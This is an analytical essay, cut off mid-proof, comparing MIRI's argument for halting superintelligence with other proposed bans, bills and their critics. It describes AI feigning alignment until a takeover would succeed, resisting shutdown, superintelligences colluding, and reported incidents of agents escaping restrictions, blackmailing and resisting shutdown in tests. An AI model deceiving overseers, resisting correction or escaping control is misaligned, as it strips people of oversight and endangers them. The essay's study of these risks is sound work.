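# MIRI's case for halting superintelligence compared with other calls to prohibit it

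## What is to be banned, and who is asking

Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that is substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies say they intend to, and since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to ban it. Some think people might someday build a safe superintelligence but could not confirm beforehand that it was safe. Others think no method will ever keep such a system under control. Still others mainly see a threat to national security, or a decision in which the public should have a say. A ban may have to last much longer for some of these reasons than for others.

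On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, a model that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across all cognitive domains), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month the company paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and on 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

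People in this debate often confuse two more terms. *Alignment* means that an AI system's goals lead it to act as its makers, or humanity, would want. *Control* means that people can direct, correct or stop the system whatever its goals are. A system can have one without the other. In November, Anews reported, OpenAI's leaders warned that a system could be hard to control once it far exceeded human understanding, even if its designers had built it to follow human intentions. A badly aligned system is a much smaller problem if its operators can always switch it off.

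### Who is asking

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has studied the technical side of alignment for about two decades. It now calls for a *halt*, an enforced worldwide stop to advances in general AI capabilities that takes effect before superintelligence exists. *The Problem*, MIRI's overview of its position, reports that the institute's research leadership puts the likelihood of human extinction at over 90% if governments do not respond soon and aggressively.

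Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence is uncontrollable in principle. On this view, further research would not help because there is no solution to find.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank founded in 2014, and its president is the MIT professor Max Tegmark. FLI organised the best-known call for a pause, in 2023, and the October 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban.

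ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, mainly tries to persuade legislators. It drafted the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Miotti, of ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both American parties.

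The American bill that reached Congress came from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Some employees of the companies it would restrict have endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

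### What counts as superintelligence

MIRI and FLI define superintelligence somewhat differently. MIRI means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's announcement of its 2025 statement, dated March 2026 on the institute's website, sets a lower threshold of AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat every living person at mathematics, programming and persuasion but remained poor at running a long project might meet FLI's definition but not MIRI's.

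ControlAI instead defines superintelligence by what it could do to a state. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal for a "kill switch" that would let ministers order data centres to shut down, describes systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The UK bill similarly covers AI that could seriously damage the country's security because it can displace, subvert or get around the human authorities in charge. Miotti goes furthest, writing of swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control".

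Whether the definition of superintelligence includes being beyond human control affects the case for how long a ban should last. If it does, a superintelligence under reliable control is a contradiction in terms, and a ban without an end date looks easy to accept. The argument then moves to whether a particular system is a superintelligence at all. MIRI and FLI define superintelligence on other grounds, which leaves open whether people can control one, so it makes sense to say that a ban should last until someone has answered that question.

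Sanders and Casar combine the two approaches. Their outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the first half of the definition required an AI to *exceed* human performance across *most* domains. This is a large change, because the earlier wording, read literally, might have covered models already on sale.

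American usage has since become more confusing. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he had ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, Common Dreams reported. In official American texts after that date, "super intelligence" may simply mean AI.

However they define superintelligence, all of these groups propose to act before it is imminent. MIRI's Technical Governance Team explains why in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team expects AGI to come first and worries that an AGI able to do AI research would improve its successors faster than people could respond, so it wants to stop capability advances before anyone builds such an AGI. The two bills also cover earlier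 stages, the British one by limiting "precursors" and the American one by pausing advanced AI. In practice, a ban on superintelligence is therefore always a ban on some of the work that leads to it, and the proposals differ on how much.

### Pauses, conditional bans and permanent bans

A fixed-length *pause* stops work for a stated time. Work then resumes unless somebody extends the pause.

A *conditional ban* has no end date. It lasts until a specific *lifting condition* is met, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to build. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they say could take decades. FLI's signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, says in Hardin's announcement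 that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because many countries keep new drugs off the market until trials show them to be safe, and people don't usually call that a ban on drugs. But while nobody can meet the conditions, a conditional ban forbids the same things as a permanent one.

A *permanent ban* has no condition for ending it. The bill by Sanders and Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence. A later Congress could repeal the law, but no scientific result would end the ban by itself. The bill also contains what news reports call a temporary pause on developing the most advanced AI systems, which would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules. That pause has no fixed length, so it is closer to a conditional ban, with an administrative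 condition instead of a scientific one.

Some supporters of a permanent ban may not want it to be permanent. According to the Los Angeles Times, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told its sponsors that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". He would have had little reason to add that qualifier if he thought the problem was unsolvable.

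All of these differ from *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without forbidding its goal. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is a borderline case. The company wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with proof that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could move as safeguards improve. According to Anews, OpenAI's leaders write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, which resembles a conditional ban. But a conditional ban stops work towards superintelligence until the problem is solved, while OpenAI's plan lets that work continue up to the next threshold. *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that sets out the proposal, also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Miotti, writing in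 September about earlier calls for pacing from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, argued that slowing the path to superintelligence would not reduce the extinction threat.

### From the 2023 letters to the 2026 bills

- March 2023: FLI publishes an open letter that asks AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that makes the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever sign it.
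- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction.
- 22 October 2025: FLI launches its statement calling for a prohibition.
- November 2025: MIRI publishes its draft international agreement, with the United States and China at the head of the coalition that would enforce it.
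- 8 September 2026: Sobel introduces the UK bill.
- 23 and 24 September 2026: Sanders and then Casar introduce their bill in the Senate (S. 5493) and the House (H.R. 10538).

The Center for AI Safety explains in its newsletter that its 2023 extinction statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas FLI's letter that year called for a specific policy on a clear time frame. Neither called for abandoning the goal of building superintelligence. A person could sign the extinction statement and continue to run an AI company, and a laboratory could have observed the six-month pause and then carried on as before. The October 2025 statement was the first of the three to call for prohibiting superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the newsletter described it.

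Legislators took up the matter over the following year. The House of Lords debated superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee remarked that it was the House's second debate on the subject within a month (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bills came after accidents that summer. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had escaped control and broken into other companies' computers. In one of these cases, in July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around their restrictions.

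Neither bill has good prospects. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both American versions are in committee. Republicans, who have shown little appetite for much milder rules, control Congress. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November 2026, but bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one had little chance of going much further.

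### Four questions for any ban

Anyone who wants to ban a technology that does not exist yet must first say what the danger is. MIRI's main concern is that a misaligned system will take over and humanity will die out. FLI's announcement adds lost jobs, lost liberties and national security risks, and Sobel speaks of a rogue power inside the country's data centres. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment and the misuse of AI, so people who do not worry about misalignment may still support it. That helps build a coalition, but it makes it harder to agree on when to end the ban, because a proof of alignment would not satisfy someone who joined out of concern about unemployment.

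Sobel, MIRI and Yampolskiy make claims of very different strength about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Sobel made the weakest claim, telling Parliament that nobody at present knows how to control it. MIRI adds that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try, with no safe way to learn from failure, but it also expects that ways to build AI without the present defects exist in principle. Yampolskiy makes the strongest claim, that no such way exists.

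A danger that nobody can yet manage does not automatically call for a ban, so the third question is why governments should not regulate superintelligence instead. Governments license and inspect many hazardous industries, and Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. The alternatives they list include strict licensing, a single joint international project, and racing to the lead while holding rivals back. They object to licensing because inspectors would need a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and regulators know no better than anyone else how to align an advanced AI. Many of the critics disagree with them about whether this is true, and whether it applies as much to the systems that companies will build next year as to superintelligence.

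The last question is what would end the ban, and the answer should follow from what is said to be unknowable or impossible. If no method for building superintelligence safely could ever work, only a permanent ban fits. If no method works yet, that argument alone doesn't justify a permanent ban, and its supporters need another reason. FLI's second condition is a different kind of reason because it doesn't concern safety. Even if scientists agreed that they could build a superintelligence safely and keep it under control, the prohibition would stand until the public wanted one.

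## MIRI's argument that alignment cannot be confirmed in time

MIRI has made its case several times for different readers. The most technical version is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and MIRI keeps a revised copy on its website. MIRI (2024) condensed the argument into a few paragraphs in a short briefing on extinction risk. *The Problem* followed in February 2025, and MIRI says it was written independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The five premises below draw on all of these texts, though the numbering isn't MIRI's.

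MIRI's arguments all assume that AI will not stop improving at roughly the human level. In *The Problem*, MIRI cites the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Developers can also give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting more chips. For these reasons, and because AI could take over AI research, MIRI expects systems of human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. Several of the objections depend on how quickly this happens.

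### 1. Training shapes behaviour, but nobody can choose or read the goals behind it

Engineers train a modern AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a *loss function*, a formula that scores how far the system's outputs are from the ones they want, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's weights to improve the score. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of these weights, as Scher and colleagues point out, and no one can edit them by hand to give the system a particular goal. The loss function measures only outputs, so two systems with different goals that behave identically in training get the same score, and the procedure has no basis for favouring either.

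MIRI divides the difficulty of alignment into *outer alignment*, which means picking the right goal, and *inner alignment*, which means getting a chosen goal into the system at all. Stories about genies and badly worded wishes are about outer alignment, but MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more fundamental problem because developers are so far from being able to make an AI pursue a goal they choose.

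The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who care about many other things. The taste for sugar and fat that once led people to good food now leads them to junk food. In MIRI's revised list, Yudkowsky adds that the mismatch became serious late, after humans were clever enough to invent things like contraception. MIRI grants that machine training is much less random than natural selection. Evolution is also only one case, and developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect a system partway through training and change course. The analogy therefore makes it plausible that a system will end up pursuing some rough proxy for its training target, but it doesn't establish how often that would happen or how bad the proxy would be.

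Yudkowsky also argues that a system's competence will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. If a system holds a false belief about the world, he says, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the trainers' wishes in every training case but departs from them elsewhere.

The usual way to make AI systems behave well is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a system's outputs and training pushes it towards outputs they would rate highly. This method already produces flattery. MIRI expects it to fail completely once systems propose plans that the raters cannot understand, and compares it to training a tiger not to eat you, which leaves its appetite unchanged.

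Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the numbers inside a network do, which might let developers read a system's goals directly. But MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI agreeing in June 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Even with better tools, training a system against a detector of dangerous thoughts would produce partly fewer dangerous thoughts and partly thoughts that the detector misses.

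### 2. Highly capable systems pursue goals

By MIRI's definition, a system shows goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like desires or feelings. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win and finds another plan when its opponent blocks one. Stockfish pursues its goal only on a chessboard, so goal-oriented behaviour isn't enough to make a superintelligence, but MIRI considers it close to necessary. A machine that can run a large engineering project for months has to notice obstacles, get round them and stay on the task, and companies are trying to build such machines.

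A system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps the goal it has and controls more resources. Shutdown and retraining are therefore obstacles, and a system that is good at removing obstacles will tend to resist them, even without a survival instinct. Yudkowsky's version in MIRI's revised list is "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead".

Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without also trying to get itself switched off. If a system is not corrigible and becomes powerful before it has the right goal, its makers may be unable to replace the goal afterwards.

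### 3. Most goals conflict with human survival

Yudkowsky relies on two ideas. *Orthogonality* is the claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not make a system kind. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different goals call for the same means, such as energy, materials and freedom from interference. People need the same energy and materials and could interfere by building a rival superintelligence. MIRI adds that even a system with nothing to fear from people might make the planet uninhabitable with waste heat from its industry. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that "we tend to die as a side effect" if such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

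One common reply is that a superintelligence would keep humans around to trade with, since economists have shown that even someone who is better at everything gains from trade. MIRI answers that the stronger party would not keep trading if it gained more by taking over, just as people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars.

MIRI also rejects the objection that nobody knows what goals an AI would have, so a good outcome is as likely as a bad one. It compares this to thinking that a lottery ticket has a 50% chance because it either wins or loses. MIRI argues that most possible goals leave no room for us. But the comparison fails if training favours the goals that do, and it might. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the first stage of training, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.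 Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that learning to imitate humans gives a model human motivations. "A predictor of birds does not become a bird," they write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This premise therefore depends heavily on the first one, because if developers could choose an AI's goals even roughly, it would matter much less that most possible goals are fatal.

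MIRI also has to show that a superintelligence would win. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, or about two hundred years of thought a week. MIRI concedes that two hundred years of thought would not bring two hundred years of technology, because experiments take time however fast the scientists think, but it expects such a nation to find ways to test less and simulate more.

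### 4. The hardest failures appear only once a system could win

Developers find most faults in AI systems by running them and seeing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's revised list that the worst faults would not show up this way. One of them is a system's behaving well in order to deceive its overseers. That takes some skill, so it appears only above a certain level of ability. Suppose, for want of better information, that it comes about halfway through the order in which alignment problems arise. Then around half of the problems would first appear after developers could no longer take good behaviour at face value. (The halfway point is only a guess, and Yudkowsky presents it as one.)

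Other faults depend on the situation. A system has no reason to consider a takeover until one would probably work. MIRI compares safety tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse high office.

Developers could try to cause the dangerous problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they foresaw all of those problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on a much more capable system, but he writes that doing all this "sounds possibly kinda hard". He also expects many problems to appear at about the same time after a sharp gain in ability, which would make them difficult to deal with one by one.

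### 5. The first real test cannot be repeated

Yudkowsky's term for that test is the *first critical try*, the first time anyone runs a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. In MIRI's revised list, he counts any system clever enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack, even if it isn't a superintelligence by MIRI's definition. People can learn from mistakes made before that point, but a large enough mistake afterwards would kill everyone.

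MIRI thinks developers cannot confirm alignment in time. They could watch how a system behaves when it has a real chance of taking over, but they need to know how it will behave before they give it that chance. They could instead rely on a theory that predicts, from behaviour in safe conditions, what the system will do in dangerous ones. MIRI says nobody is close to having such a theory. It adds that even a promising one could be tested only once in the conditions that matter, and that everyone would die if it were wrong.

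Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that the world also had a time limit. The necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms spreads, so he expected that two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five others could too. He wrote that an agreement among the leading powers would only postpone this unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. MIRI now campaigns for something close to such a stop. A halt would remove the time limit, but whenever it ended, developers would still have only one attempt, because they could not test the first dangerous system in the relevant conditions before running it. The halt would be meant to give researchers time to develop a theory good enough to trust on that attempt.

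### Why MIRI distrusts a crash programme

In its 2024 briefing, MIRI rejected the alternative of a government-funded crash programme to solve alignment, like the one that built the US atomic bomb. It argued that even a well-funded programme could not correctly identify "solutions that won't kill us". The later web version, *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, makes the same objection with the milder phrase "adequate solutions".

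MIRI's complaint is mostly about how alignment proposals would be judged. *The Problem* argues that whoever chooses the experts to assess them needs enough expertise to pick those experts out from many people with strong incentives to oversell their favourite ideas, to themselves as well as to regulators. The programme would then have to answer only to people willing to reject every proposal if all of them were bad, and MIRI thinks there are too few such people. In MIRI's revised list, Yudkowsky says more bluntly that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise because the field cannot recognise real progress.

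In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to alchemy. They write that even if many alchemists in the year 1100 had come up with half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked. More plans help only if at least some of the planners understand the subject.

MIRI's main example of bad judgement in practice is OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a team to align superintelligence and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, the team's former leader, said the company had severely under-resourced it. But this shows a company neglecting safety research, which is a different failure from that of a well-funded government programme that can't tell good ideas from bad ones. The second failure may be likely too, but MIRI offers less evidence for it.

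The argument also creates a difficulty for MIRI, because a halt would leave alignment to the same field, which cannot yet judge its own results. MIRI's answer is that a halt would give the field more time. MIRI can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers, and the field would presumably learn to judge its results along the way, as chemistry eventually did.

### From 90% to 10%

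MIRI's research leadership estimates a chance of over 90% that, if governments take no aggressive action, somebody will build a superintelligence and it will kill everyone. MIRI offers this number as a judgement rather than the result of a calculation.

An argument that needs five premises to be true is demanding. If each premise has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To get above 90%, each premise would need a chance of about 98%. This calculation may be unfair to MIRI, which argues that many different pathways lead to catastrophe, so one false premise would not necessarily make us safe.

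MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, is less certain. In Clearer Thinking's interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he said that on some days he would put the chance of a very bad outcome at 75% or more, and on more optimistic days at perhaps 25%. He doesn't spend much time on the exact figure, because he thinks anything approaching double digits is unacceptable when the whole of civilisation is at stake.

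MIRI's Technical Governance Team has turned this into a separate argument. Scher and colleagues expressly decline to defend in full the view that alignment is on course to fail, and start instead from the lower estimates that many experts give. Yoshua Bengio said 20% in 2023, and Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25%. Governments already demand strict precautions, for instance in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They argue that a government that took a 10% risk of extinction as seriously as it takes reactor accidents would not let anyone run that risk.

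A reader can accept this with far less confidence in the five premises than MIRI has, so it is much easier to defend. It still needs support, because the 10% comes from people's opinions and the experts are divided. In a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower chance.

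The nuclear comparison also supports strict safety rules better than it supports a ban, since governments license reactors. To argue that a 10% risk justifies a halt, Scher and colleagues also need their objection to licensing, which is that regulators know no better than anyone else how to align an advanced AI. That objection comes from the longer argument, so the shorter one doesn't entirely replace it.

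Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, believes the risk from AI is far too high but doubts that a halt would lower it. In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), he finds the sound parts of MIRI's argument strong enough to justify being half as worried as MIRI, which is still very worried. He also agrees that building an "off switch" for AI development is the most urgent task. But he opposes a long halt now because he fears that developers would carry on in a black market without safety rules, and that work might resume afterwards faster and less carefully than if it had never stopped.

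### What MIRI does not claim

MIRI does not consider alignment impossible, as Steven Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though the book's title leads many readers to think it does. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple methods that turned out to work. With that textbook, he writes, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months".

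Yudkowsky takes his example of a simple method from the history of neural networks. For decades researchers built them with sigmoid functions, which are complicated and pass training signals badly through many layers. The ReLU, which replaced them and worked much better, is just max(x, 0), which gives x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt at superintelligence to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids. He says human scientists could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries, but that success on the first critical try is out of reach at the present rate of progress.

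In MIRI's revised list, he says he would accept a powerful AI that did some decisive piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for proof or perfection either. By that standard, nearly all of the difficulty is in leaving anyone alive.

MIRI's claims about the near future are also limited. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that he doesn't regard today's chatbots or self-driving cars as existential dangers, and that building a superintelligence that people could steer would be the best thing humanity could do for its future. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a detailed story of extinction in the second part of their book, but in *Resources for Part II* they say it isn't a prediction.

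The case therefore depends, like the book's warning, on current techniques and understanding of AI. If researchers learned how to give an AI a chosen goal and confirm that the AI had it, the first premise would be false and most of the argument would fail.

### Learning step by step

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't accept that developers have only one chance to get alignment right. In his view, each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can find what went wrong and fix it before the next. Transformer quotes him as saying, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Developers would then build the safeguards for a very powerful system on those for a slightly weaker one, after many rounds of correction.

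Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the story of the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to the hull and told critics that it would detect any trouble in advance. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble and then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had the readings but no theory it could use to work out which ones meant danger.

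MIRI thinks AI developers are in a worse position than the builders of the *Titan* submersible, because experts could examine the *Titan*'s wreckage and work out why it failed. Even if people could somehow return from an AI catastrophe, they still would not know what the system had been thinking.

The story is a good answer to anyone who believes that monitoring alone will keep us safe, but a weaker one to Leike, who proposes changing the safeguards as well as monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that submarines in general became safe through trial and error, after many early ones crashed, flooded or exploded. They deny that AI developers could recover from equivalent losses. Leike's method works only if every serious fault first appears in a form that people survive, and the fourth premise rules this out.

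Some people also argue that developers must keep building stronger systems to learn about them. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that current models already offer plenty to study. They point to cases of blackmail and resistance to shutdown in extreme test settings, and say that no one has worked out exactly why any of them happened. That seems right, but it doesn't show that any explanations found would also hold for more capable models.

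Another objection, from McCluskey, is that the first try doesn't have to be exactly right, because corrigibility has what he calls a basin of attraction. A mostly corrigible AI would help its makers find and fix the ways in which it isn't corrigible, so it would tend to become more so. MIRI has long held that corrigibility conflicts with goal pursuit. Yudkowsky compares instilling it to training a system on arithmetic until it understands the subject, then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. McCluskey replies that this conflict arises only when designers give the AI other goals that compete with corrigibility. He favours a proposal by Max Harms that avoids such goals.

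If McCluskey is right, developers have much more room for error on the first try than MIRI thinks. But the system still has to be within the basin of corrigibility, and one that only appeared corrigible would look to its developers as if it were inside when it was not.

### Where the dangerous regime begins

The single-attempt argument divides AI development into a period when mistakes are survivable and one when they aren't. Critics question how much changes at the boundary. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes the argument as much weaker than its proponents claim and reconstructs it as a problem of prediction: developers train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in settings where it can do little harm, and cannot tell what it will do with far more ability and freedom.

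The question is then how well good behaviour carries over from one regime to the other. In a discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter agrees that the two regimes differ but says they may be alike in the respects that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Something about the new conditions has to break the old behaviour, and the fact that mistakes are now fatal doesn't do so alone.

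This is a fair criticism of the short version of MIRI's argument, but in the longer version MIRI does explain what changes. A system that can win has an option it never had before, and if it was behaving well only for lack of a better option, it would stop then. But that reply assumes the system has hidden goals of its own. For a system that really is well disposed, moving to the dangerous regime may be no worse than shipping it to Australia. With the single-attempt argument, MIRI claims that developers couldn't tell the two kinds of system apart in advance, but it needs its claims about training to establish which kind they will have built.

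Other critics doubt that the boundary is sharp. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's *The Problem* argues that several years of roughly human-level AI in fields such as software and computer security would make the takeover argument considerably more complicated. The world would then have years of experience with capable AI, and a great deal of AI labour for defence, before anything wildly superhuman appeared.

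McCluskey expects such a period to make a halt easier. An AI about as capable as Elon Musk would be well placed to judge the danger of building a smarter one. Even if it were misaligned, it might warn its developers, because the smarter system could threaten its goals too. He is also about 85% confident that, before any AI can conquer the world, one will be able to persuade most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons.

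In MIRI's revised list, Yudkowsky argues that having many AIs would not protect people, because twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. His argument is about superintelligences, which could reason about each other's code in ways that humans cannot, while the critics are discussing the years before any exist.

MIRI's better reply is that no one would get a second try even if the transition were gradual. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, would be able to win a conflict with humanity, and developers might not notice when gradual progress had taken them past that point. MIRI cites the difficulty of predicting this point as a reason not to wait and see. Gradual progress would still be valuable because it would give people more time to prepare and perhaps more reason to stop, but they would have to act without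 knowing how much time was left.

### Letting AI do the research

OpenAI's disbanded team planned to have AI solve alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that Anthropic now seems to treat that approach as a central part of its own strategy. The possibility that AI could solve alignment is probably the most important objection to MIRI's argument in practice. If AI systems could do decades of alignment research in a year, the problem might not need generations of human researchers, and a long halt would be hard to justify.

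The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that alignment work is too hard for a safe AI assistant. Human scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years on understanding intelligence, and an AI that could finish the job would be clever enough to be strategic and deceptive. People also couldn't check its work, since they couldn't tell a correct solution from a mistaken one, or an honest solution from a trap. Sending a flawed plan back for revision doesn't help much, because the AI can keep revising until the plan is too complicated for the developers to find any remaining flaws.

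The reply is strongest against a plan to hand over the whole problem at once. It is weaker if researchers can break the work into pieces, such as running experiments or looking for holes in someone else's proposal, and check each piece separately. People can often verify an answer they could not have found. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this is true of alignment. They point out that researchers already fail to tell good plans from bad ones when every plan comes from a human, nobody is trying to fool them, and they have years to think.

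McCluskey is about 70% confident that researchers already have the basic ideas they need for alignment. He thinks much of the remaining difficulty is telling the good ideas from the bad and combining the good ones. He also wants governments to require AI companies to regularly ask their best models how risky it would be to build the next one, since asking would take almost no effort and could help. MIRI would have to ask how anyone could know that the model was telling the truth.

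## The argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled at all

MIRI expects that people could learn to align a superintelligence if they had enough time, but Yampolskiy thinks no amount of time would be enough. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that general superintelligence had to be banned permanently, not just paused. He said its makers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever hacks or misuses it.

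People who call superintelligence uncontrollable usually rely on some mixture of three claims. The first is a theorem that no program can correctly judge the safety of every other program. The second is that control and safety conflict, so people would have to give up some of one to get the other. The third is that nobody has ever shown control to be possible. The theorem is beyond dispute, but people often wrongly cite it as if it also established the other two.

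Yampolskiy (2022) also sets a high standard for control in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, which considers the hardest case, an AI that repeatedly improves itself. He accepts that research can make AI safer, but not 100% safe, and he thinks anything less than 100% is unacceptable when humanity could die out. So "uncontrollable" here means that nobody can guarantee control, which is a weaker claim than saying that every superintelligence will escape.

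### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps printing the next whole number. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. To know whether it will ever stop, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

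In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. If someone had a program called Halt that always gave the right answer, they could use it to write a contrary program. The contrary program takes the code of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program would finish when run on its own code. It then runs for ever if Halt predicts that the other program will finish, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. When the contrary program is run on its own code, it does the reverse of whatever Halt predicts, so Halt gets at least one case wrong.

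Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*, which means no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Many individual cases, like the countdown, are still easy to answer.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's result to AI. They made things as easy as possible for the people in charge by assuming that somebody had already defined harm precisely. Their proof goes like this:

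1. Suppose there is a perfect harm-checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Choose any computation at all and call it T. You don't need to know whether T ever finishes.
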